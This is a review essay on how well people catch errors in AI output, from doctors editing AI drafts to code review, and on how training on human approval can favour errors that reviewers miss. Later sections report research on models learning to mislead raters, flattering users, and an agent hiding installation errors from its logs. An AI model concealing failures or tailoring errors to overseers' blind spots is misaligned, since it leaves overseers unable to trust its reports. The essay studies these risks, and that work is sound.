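Some health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors do this with 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

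In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. For each faulty draft, 35 to 45 percent of the doctors sent it without edits, and at least another fifth edited the message but left the error in. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

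Reviewers at medical journals also miss about two thirds of the serious errors, but these doctors had an easier task in some ways. They read short messages about ordinary medical problems, with one planted error in each faulty draft, while Baxt's reviewers read a whole paper containing 23 errors. However, the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies, so they may have been less careful than usual. Biro and colleagues had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the doctors would have caught more errors if a nurse had written the same drafts.

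*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, does have a comparison group. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

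The doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the cases that contained a planted error.

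So the doctors often resisted the bad advice or never looked at it, but it still lowered their scores by almost 30 percentage points. The trial can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had it.

A year later, the same team tried to reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course in AI. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The course alone was evidently not enough. The light showed the doctors which cases to doubt,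 so the result fits the earlier evidence that specific hints help more than general warnings.

### When wrong advice is worse than none

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate comes from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023.

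In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent, respectively, when it was wrong.

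The three groups of radiologists looked equally good when the suggestions were right, and their differences in skill mattered only when a suggestion was wrong. A company that judges its reviewers by how well they and the AI system perform together could miss similar differences in their ability to catch errors.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so some of the drop may come from losing the help of a right one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers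 went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, so the false marks did not appear to sway them in this small study.

People outside medicine are no better at resisting wrong AI answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People accepted the wrong answers 80 percent of the time (The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*). When the chatbot was wrong, only about 31 percent of their answers were correct, yet having a chatbot still made them more confident (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). The 80 percent probably covers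 only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, since accepting 80 percent of all the wrong answers would have left at most 20 percent correct.

Wrong advice can also replace knowledge that people already have. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to it answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. They also almost never said "I don't know". They said it more often when rewarded for accuracy, but still much less often than people without AI. These experiments suggest that AI advice makes reviewers less likely to tell a supervisor when they are unsure.

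### Would more distrust help?

Telling people to be more sceptical, so that they accept less bad advice, could also make them reject more good advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice but also 28 percent of the right advice. These rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.3, which is little better than guessing. People looking for false terms in trivia questions had a *d′* of at least 1.4.

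The researchers tried several ways of presenting the advice. People rejected 43.8 percent of the wrong advice with one version and 35.4 percent with another. But with the first version they also rejected more of the good advice, 32.2 percent compared with 22.6 percent. Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, was 0.31 with the first version and 0.38 with the second, so the presentation mostly changed how readily they objected.

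Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so even a modest tendency to reject it lowered accuracy considerably. Participants introduced an error in 20.8 percent of trials and corrected one in 9.7 percent. They were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had accepted all the advice. More distrust would have lowered their accuracy further. It helps only if people can tell which advice to distrust, or if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

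### Does it matter who people think the author is?

Comparing AI output with human work is hard because the two differ in many ways. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, avoided this problem by changing only the label that identified the author. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because people have always done it. Four groups saw the comments labeled as the work of a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and a fifth group saw no label.

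| Label on the comments | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings whether they were labeled as human or AI, with an average of 3.84. But people who thought they were reading a human's comments rated sound ones only about half a point higher than fallacious ones, while those who thought they were reading an AI's comments rated sound ones about 1.3 points higher. So people who saw the human label were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, not just more generous.

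This is the best evidence that people check AI output *better* than they check each other's work. But people who saw no label were as strict as those who saw the "AI" label, so the "human" label seems to have made readers more lenient, rather than the "AI" label making them stricter. People who thought a human had written the comments with help from AI were lenient too. Much AI-written work reaches reviewers under a colleague's name, and they may well be just as lenient with it. The participants were ordinary internet users who read short opinions after an introduction to fallacies, so experts checking a long report might behave differently.

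Programmers seem to look longer at code labelled as AI-written, though nobody has shown that they find more faults in it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, and the researchers had planted faults in it and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60 percent longer when it had the label. Their eyes moved in equally small steps with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness.

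Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many of the faults people found, though it would have been easy to do. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may be useful.

### Fluent text and the signs of carelessness

A person who gets facts wrong often makes other mistakes too, so misspelt names and a missing column in a report give readers a reason to check the sums. A language model's spelling and grammar are usually as good in false sentences as in true ones, so readers lose this clue.

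Raters also reward good writing for its own sake. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4 wrote answers of roughly 100 words, some with "one minor factual error", such as a wrong number or an invented name. Raters tended to prefer the answers with factual errors to answers that were short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji therefore proposed rating accuracy separately from qualities such as fluency, so that good style can't make up for a false statement (*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, 2025).

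Confident wording has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), varied how assertive answers sounded. People preferred the assertive ones, and the tone also affected which errors they marked. People's overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies.

Both studies used models from 2023, but newer experiments had similar results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave people AI suggestions for decisions about tutoring. When the suggestion was wrong, people made more mistakes than a group that had no AI. Adding a written explanation made them follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting the relevant passage made no clear difference. The explanation gave people more to check, but it seems to have made the wrong suggestions more convincing. Tutors followed wrong suggestions less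 often than people recruited online, so some knowledge of the subject helped.

Good writing can also overcome a bias against AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice. They gave it an average of 3.91 for quality when it was labelled as human-written and 3.60 when it was labelled as AI-written. But advice that a language model had actually written scored 4.17 for showing an understanding of the person's situation, compared with 3.50 for advice from humans. These are different scales, so the two gaps can't be compared directly, but people who say they distrust AI may still like what it writes.

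People catch a machine's errors much better when the errors are obvious. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a far better result than Biro's doctors achieved. Speech recognition often replaces a word with one that makes no sense, and a doctor who dictated the note also remembers what it should say. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot in these notes too.

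### More than people can read

People usually take longer to write than to read, which limits how much reviewers have to read, but AI removes that limit. A health system in New York had a language model draft a reply to every patient message, even though 80 percent of the messages never received a response. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that the 75 doctors and other staff used only 19.4 percent of the drafts, and that the unneeded drafts gave them more to review.

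In open-source software, a lot of AI-written code gets no human check. Programmers submit changes to a project as pull requests, which somebody else is supposed to review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI systems do most of the reviewing when there is any. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI also close without an explicit review.

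Whether another person reviews AI-generated code may depend more on who submits it than on how people feel about AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 projects, mainly from AI developers. Another person reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. The rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work. But it had been only about 50 percent for the same people in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so their code was already getting less review than other contributors' code.

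When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to approve it without careful checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more work.

### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

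Because of the prevalence effect, a reviewer may miss a larger share of errors as a model improves, even though fewer errors get through in total. The reviewer also has to read more output for each error they catch.

Suppose doctors at a clinic check 1,000 AI-drafted replies to patients each month (the numbers are invented). With the old model, 200 drafts are wrong and the doctors catch half of them, so 100 wrong replies reach patients. With a new model, only 20 drafts are wrong, but the doctors catch just a quarter of them, so 15 reach patients. The doctors' miss rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, but patients receive far fewer wrong replies.

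The clinic should clearly switch to the new model. But its doctors now catch one error in every 200 drafts they read, down from one in every ten. At a minute per draft, that is more than three hours of reading for each catch. They might naturally start skimming, or a manager might ask why they are checking at all. If the clinic also responds to the better model by sending ten times as many AI-written replies, 150 bad ones will reach patients each month, more than with the old model, even if the doctors keep up.

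In Biro's experiment, 4 of 18 drafts (22 percent) were wrong. The researchers suspected that the many good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant, but they didn't test this by varying the share of bad ones.

### Did quality fall when output doubled?

One company's records suggest that human review can become much thinner without a visible drop in quality. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The developers roughly reached it after ten months, by which time the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

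| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without commenting. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

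This is evidence against a collapse in quality. If reviewers had been approving a lot of code that broke the product, developers would have had to undo much of it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored code soon after adding it. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-authored pull request, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

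The reviewers also don't seem to have trusted AI-authored code more. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9 percent more comments. Review became thinner mainly because there was so much more code.

But reverts are a poor measure of missed errors. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to remove the change rather than repair it. The count leaves out security flaws that nobody has exploited yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. AI tools also make repairs easier, so developers may patch mistakes that they would once have reverted. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes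 were for old or new code.

As with published papers, even a perfect count of the errors that got through wouldn't show what share of errors the reviewers had missed. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes used to contain a serious mistake and reviewers caught 5 of them. If only 6 in every 100 AI-written changes contain a serious mistake and reviewers catch 1 of them, then 5 still get through. The revert rate would stay the same, but the miss rate would rise from 50 to 83 percent.

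The AI reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people no longer caught. Or human review may never have stopped many of the mistakes that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost less protection than the fall in human review suggests. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which only about 15 percent of the changes prompted by code review affected what the program did, while most of the rest improved its structure or documentation.

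## How could training on approval favour the errors people miss?

Training on approval removes the errors people notice much faster than the ones they overlook, so overlooked errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Correct work usually becomes more common relative to both kinds of error. But if a model can't produce correct work, or if people approve a persuasive error more readily than the truth, overlooked errors can come to make up most of its output.

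### What repeated approval leaves behind

Suppose a model produces several kinds of output. Kind *i* starts with a share *a*ᵢ of the total, and reviewers approve it at a rate *p*ᵢ. The developers keep what the reviewers approve, train the next version to produce the same mixture, and repeat. Each round multiplies every kind by its approval rate, so after *n* rounds:

share of kind *i* = *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢⁿ / (the sum of *a*ⱼ*p*ⱼⁿ over all kinds *j*)

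Say half of the model's answers are correct, 40 percent contain an error that is easy to see, and 10 percent contain one that is hard to see. Reviewers approve 95 percent of the correct answers, 20 percent of those with easy-to-see errors, and 80 percent of those with hard-to-see errors.

| Rounds | Correct | Easily seen errors | Hard-to-see errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 68% |
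| 1 | 74.8% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 32% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 24% |
| 10 | 96.5% | almost 0% | 3.5% | 20% |

After three rounds, the share of wrong answers has fallen from 50 to about 11 percent, but the reviewers now catch only 24 percent of the errors, down from 68 percent. They are as careful and skilled as before, but the errors they used to catch were mostly easy ones, and few of those are left. The prevalence effect, which this calculation leaves out, would probably lower the detection rate further.

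A kind of output becomes more common in a round if its approval rate is above the average. In the first round the average is 63.5 percent, so the hard-to-see errors, at 80 percent, become more common. After that the average is above 80 percent, so they decline, but slowly. Each round makes easy-to-see errors 4.75 times rarer relative to correct answers, but hard-to-see errors only 1.19 times rarer.

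Training on approval can make one kind of error more common relative to another only if reviewers miss it more often. Braz's reviewers missed 35 percent of the SQL injections and 79 percent of the unchecked quantities. If reviewers with those miss rates approve any code in which they find no flaw, three rounds of training on the approved code would make unchecked quantities about 11 times as common, relative to SQL injections, as they were at the start.

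The difference between random and consistent errors also matters when a program does the checking. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that a checker with random errors mostly slowed a model's learning, while one that consistently approved certain wrong answers could stop or reverse it. The checker's overall error rate at the start didn't predict which would happen. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of automatic checking, but added that random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy under some training set-ups.

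In real training, unlike in the formula, a new version doesn't reproduce the approved mixture exactly, and it may make kinds of error the old one never made. Approval rates also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that people's tastes shift as they see more of a model's output. They show mathematically that if training uses only outputs people have picked, whatever has an early advantage can end up dominating. Mixing in enough reference data from elsewhere prevents this, which suggests that developers could limit the drift by including work they already know to be correct.

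### When correct work loses

In the table, correct answers eventually dominate because reviewers approve them more often than either kind of error. This can fail in two ways.

The model may be unable to produce a correct answer, in which case the share of correct answers stays at zero, however much reviewers would like them. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, so that 80 percent of its answers contain easy-to-see errors and 20 percent contain hard-to-see ones. After three rounds of training, 94 percent of its answers contain hard-to-see errors. The approval rate has risen from 32 to 76 percent, so anyone watching it would think the training was going well, even though the model still hasn't solved the problem once.

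In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found the same barrier in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable checker. They compare this kind of training to natural selection. Real AI models may do somewhat better, because practice on easier problems can teach them some of what they need for harder ones.

A less extreme version of this affects weak models, which solve some problems but not many. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a small set of tests. They then ran many more tests on the programs that passed. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Extra attempts don't solve this, because they give the model more chances to pass the tests but don't change the share of passing programs that are correct. In the example above,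 if a model writes drafts until a reviewer approves one, the approved draft will be right 75 percent of the time, however many drafts it takes.

Correct work can also lose out because people like an error better. Suppose reviewers approve only 70 percent of correct answers, perhaps because the truth is complicated or unwelcome, and everything else in the example stays the same. The share of correct answers rises from 50 percent to 76 percent in three rounds, as the easy-to-see errors disappear. Then it starts to fall, because reviewers approve 80 percent of the hard-to-see errors, and after 13 rounds most answers are wrong.

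So early progress doesn't show that training will end well. Rad and colleagues use a simple test: subtract the approval rate for wrong answers from the approval rate for correct ones. The model improves if the difference is positive and gets worse if it is negative. In this example the difference starts at plus 38 percentage points (70 minus 32) and ends near minus 10 (70 minus 80), because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to approve. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift, in which case the test shows only whether the model is improving or getting worse at that moment.

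Reviewers could plausibly prefer an error. Emerson's reviewers were more willing to recommend publication when an otherwise identical manuscript reported a positive result. If a treatment makes no difference, a model that wrongly reports a benefit would get more approval than one that reports the truth.

### Reward models and the drift penalty

Developers who use RLHF usually train on a reward model's scores, with the drift penalty, and don't filter outputs by approval. The result has much the same form. If the training works perfectly, the odds of one output against another change like this:

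new odds of *i* against *j* = old odds × exp((*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/β)

Here *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two outputs' scores, and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the model can move far from where it started, and small differences in score have large effects. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same whether the scores come from human preferences or an automatic check of correctness.

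Repeated filtering is a special case where the score is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 1/*n*. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for the case where people pick their favourite from a large number of outputs. Retraining on their picks *t* times is equivalent to reward training with β = 1/*t*. If the retraining continues indefinitely, the model produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs it could produce at the start.

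Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a subtly wrong one 55 percent of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the correct answer 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 7.4. Training amplifies a slight preference for the error just as strongly. If raters choose the wrong answer 55 percent of the time, and correct answers start out five times as common, the wrong ones end up outnumbering them by about three to two.

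Weakening the penalty can also raise quality at first and then lower it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up only 2 percent of the starting model's output and has a quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score, just ahead of the best output. Average quality starts at 0.74. By the formula above, it rises to about 0.86 as the penalty weakens, because the best output becomes more common and the 0.6 output less so. If the penalty weakens further, quality falls towards 0.4 as the rare output replaces the best one.

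A reward model learns only from its raters' choices, so it inherits their blind spots. If raters never notice a certain kind of error, the model predicts their choices best by giving answers with and without it the same score. The model can correct for some carelessness. If one rater in ten notices an error, the average preference for answers containing it falls slightly, and the model may learn this from thousands of comparisons, provided it can recognise the error itself.

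A reward model can also learn to favour features that make raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters preferred assertive answers and were less likely to spot the factual errors in them. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour an assertive tone, which would make false statements harder for later raters to spot.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for a related flaw in publicly available reward models. For each question in which the user had a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The corrections scored higher on the rest, but training on these scores would still push a model towards the user's mistake in a large minority of cases.

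### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the reviewer could read the whole output, but someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, often sees only a log or summary of what it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In their theory, the rater knows that some of what happened is out of sight. They consider the different events that could have produced the log, give each a probability, and judge the log by the average value of those events. Raters then usually prefer the log that looks more valuable. RLHF therefore trains the agent to maximise apparent value, which may be higher or lower than true value. Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both in comparison with the best possible agent:

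- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to raters than the best agent would, and they overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: the agent does worse work than the best agent would, and raters underestimate it less. It has given up some real value to make its work look good.

They prove that if the agent that looks best is not truly the best, at least one of these must occur. An agent's apparent value minus its true value equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This difference is larger for the agent that looks best than for the truly best agent, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

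In one of their examples, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing both is worth 11, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA and failing is worth −4, or −4 − *r* if the agent hid the error, where *r* is how much the rater dislikes hidden errors.

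If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only that the drivers installed correctly, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let *h* be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure after seeing this log. The log's apparent value is then 1 − *h*(5 + *r*), which is higher than the −4 for an honest failure whenever *h* is less than 5/(5 + *r*).

Suppose that *r* is 5, that CUDA installs successfully half of the time, and that the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20 percent. The averages are then:

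| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. When the installation fails, the agent can't show the rater a success, so it gets more approval by hiding the failure than by showing it.

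A more suspicious rater would prevent this but could cause the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in five. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because trying to install CUDA is worth −1 on average. But if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80 percent, stopping will seem to be worth −7. RLHF would then teach the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message at least shows the rater that it hid nothing. As in the experiments on AI advice, more distrust reduces one kind of mistake but makes another more likely.

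The theory makes strong assumptions: a single rater with fixed values makes an unlimited number of comparisons, and training finds the agent with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues consider this rater optimistic, since real people are less consistent, and they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

But the theory may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the rater's beliefs don't change as the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues note that if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Real raters could get somewhat closer to this by learning from experience, but they would first have to discover some of the hidden failures.

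A journal reviewer has a different problem, because the wrong subtraction is on the page. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof that is too hard for them. It suggests working out what the rater believed and treating the praise as approval of that. With the simulated robot hand, for example, developers could have rewarded grasping the object, which is what the raters thought they saw.

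Correcting for what raters can't see requires a good account of what they believe, and even a perfect one may not be enough. Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding its errors because the rater's choices were compatible with more than one set of values.

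### Selection without intent

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The formula contains only starting shares and approval rates, so its result is the same whether a hard-to-see error is deliberate or accidental. Lang and colleagues call an agent "deceptive" if it gains by giving people false beliefs, whatever its intentions.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied small programming models trained with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The models were already writing these wrong programs before training, and the share of them didn't grow during training. This is evidence that such errors can get through without any learned cheating, but not that training makes them more common.

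In plants, selection has produced disguises that no mind intended. Farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever doesn't look like the crop, and *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes how this has produced weeds that resemble the crop, including a barnyard grass that looks like rice. In India, farmers had trouble telling wild rice from cultivated rice, so they were given a variety with purple leaves and could pull up anything green. But the wild rice interbred with the purple variety, and *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* reports that within about 20 years, so many of the weeds carried the gene for purple leaves that farmers could no longer rely on colour.

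A model that understood its reviewers could make matters worse by aiming for their blind spots, producing new hard-to-see errors as well as preserving old ones. But even if a developer searches a model for signs of such a plan and finds none, the model may still have learned, without planning to, to make the errors its reviewers miss.

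## Has this selection been observed in trained models?

In at least two experiments, training on ratings made small models more misleading, and in April 2025 it helped make a version of ChatGPT overly flattering. But the best-known experiment has flaws that make it weak evidence about ordinary training. The evidence is strongest for cases where the model can't work out the right answer or the rater can't check it.

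### People judging answers and programs

Wen and colleagues trained two language models and measured how often people approved the models' mistakes before and after training. Both models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

One model answered reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other model wrote programs for competition-style problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, which averaged 34.

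For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. Because they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This substitute agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

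Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

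| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of wrong work | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in approval of all work | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after the training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

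The first row covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase therefore comes from its wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from easy mistakes disappearing and leaving harder questions behind.

The models' accuracy barely improved. For programs, overall approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Evaluators who had only become more lenient would have approved more correct programs too, so this looks like a loss of sensitivity. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

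The reviewers don't seem to have tried less hard after the training. They used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after it. They spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### How the mistakes changed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Before training, its argument might support one answer in the first half and the other in the second, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments usually supported a single answer. The model also got better at quoting real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator could check the quotation and still be misled.

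After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model's programs tended to pass. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests, while the trained model's passed only 26.8 percent. Evaluators easily found the mistake in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear, but they approved the trained model's program because it passed every test they wrote.

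Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would fail on unusual inputs, such as lines that read past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines, as we would expect if training selected for evaluators' approval.

The researchers measured how complex the programs were, but they identified most of the other changes by reading examples and evaluators' comments, so it is hard to say how common each one was.

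Wen's team also tried a probe, a tool that looks for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's programming model. This fits the idea that convincing mistakes can spread without any plan to deceive, although the probe could also have missed a different kind of plan.

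### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the question-answering part of the experiment had not given the models the information they needed. They had planned to build on Wen's work, but when they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. This made them suspicious, so they read the code.

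The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its usual length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could assess whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check whether it was.

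An appendix to Wen's paper lists what the reward model received, and the passage isn't on the list. But this is easy to overlook, and the paper passed peer review at ICLR.

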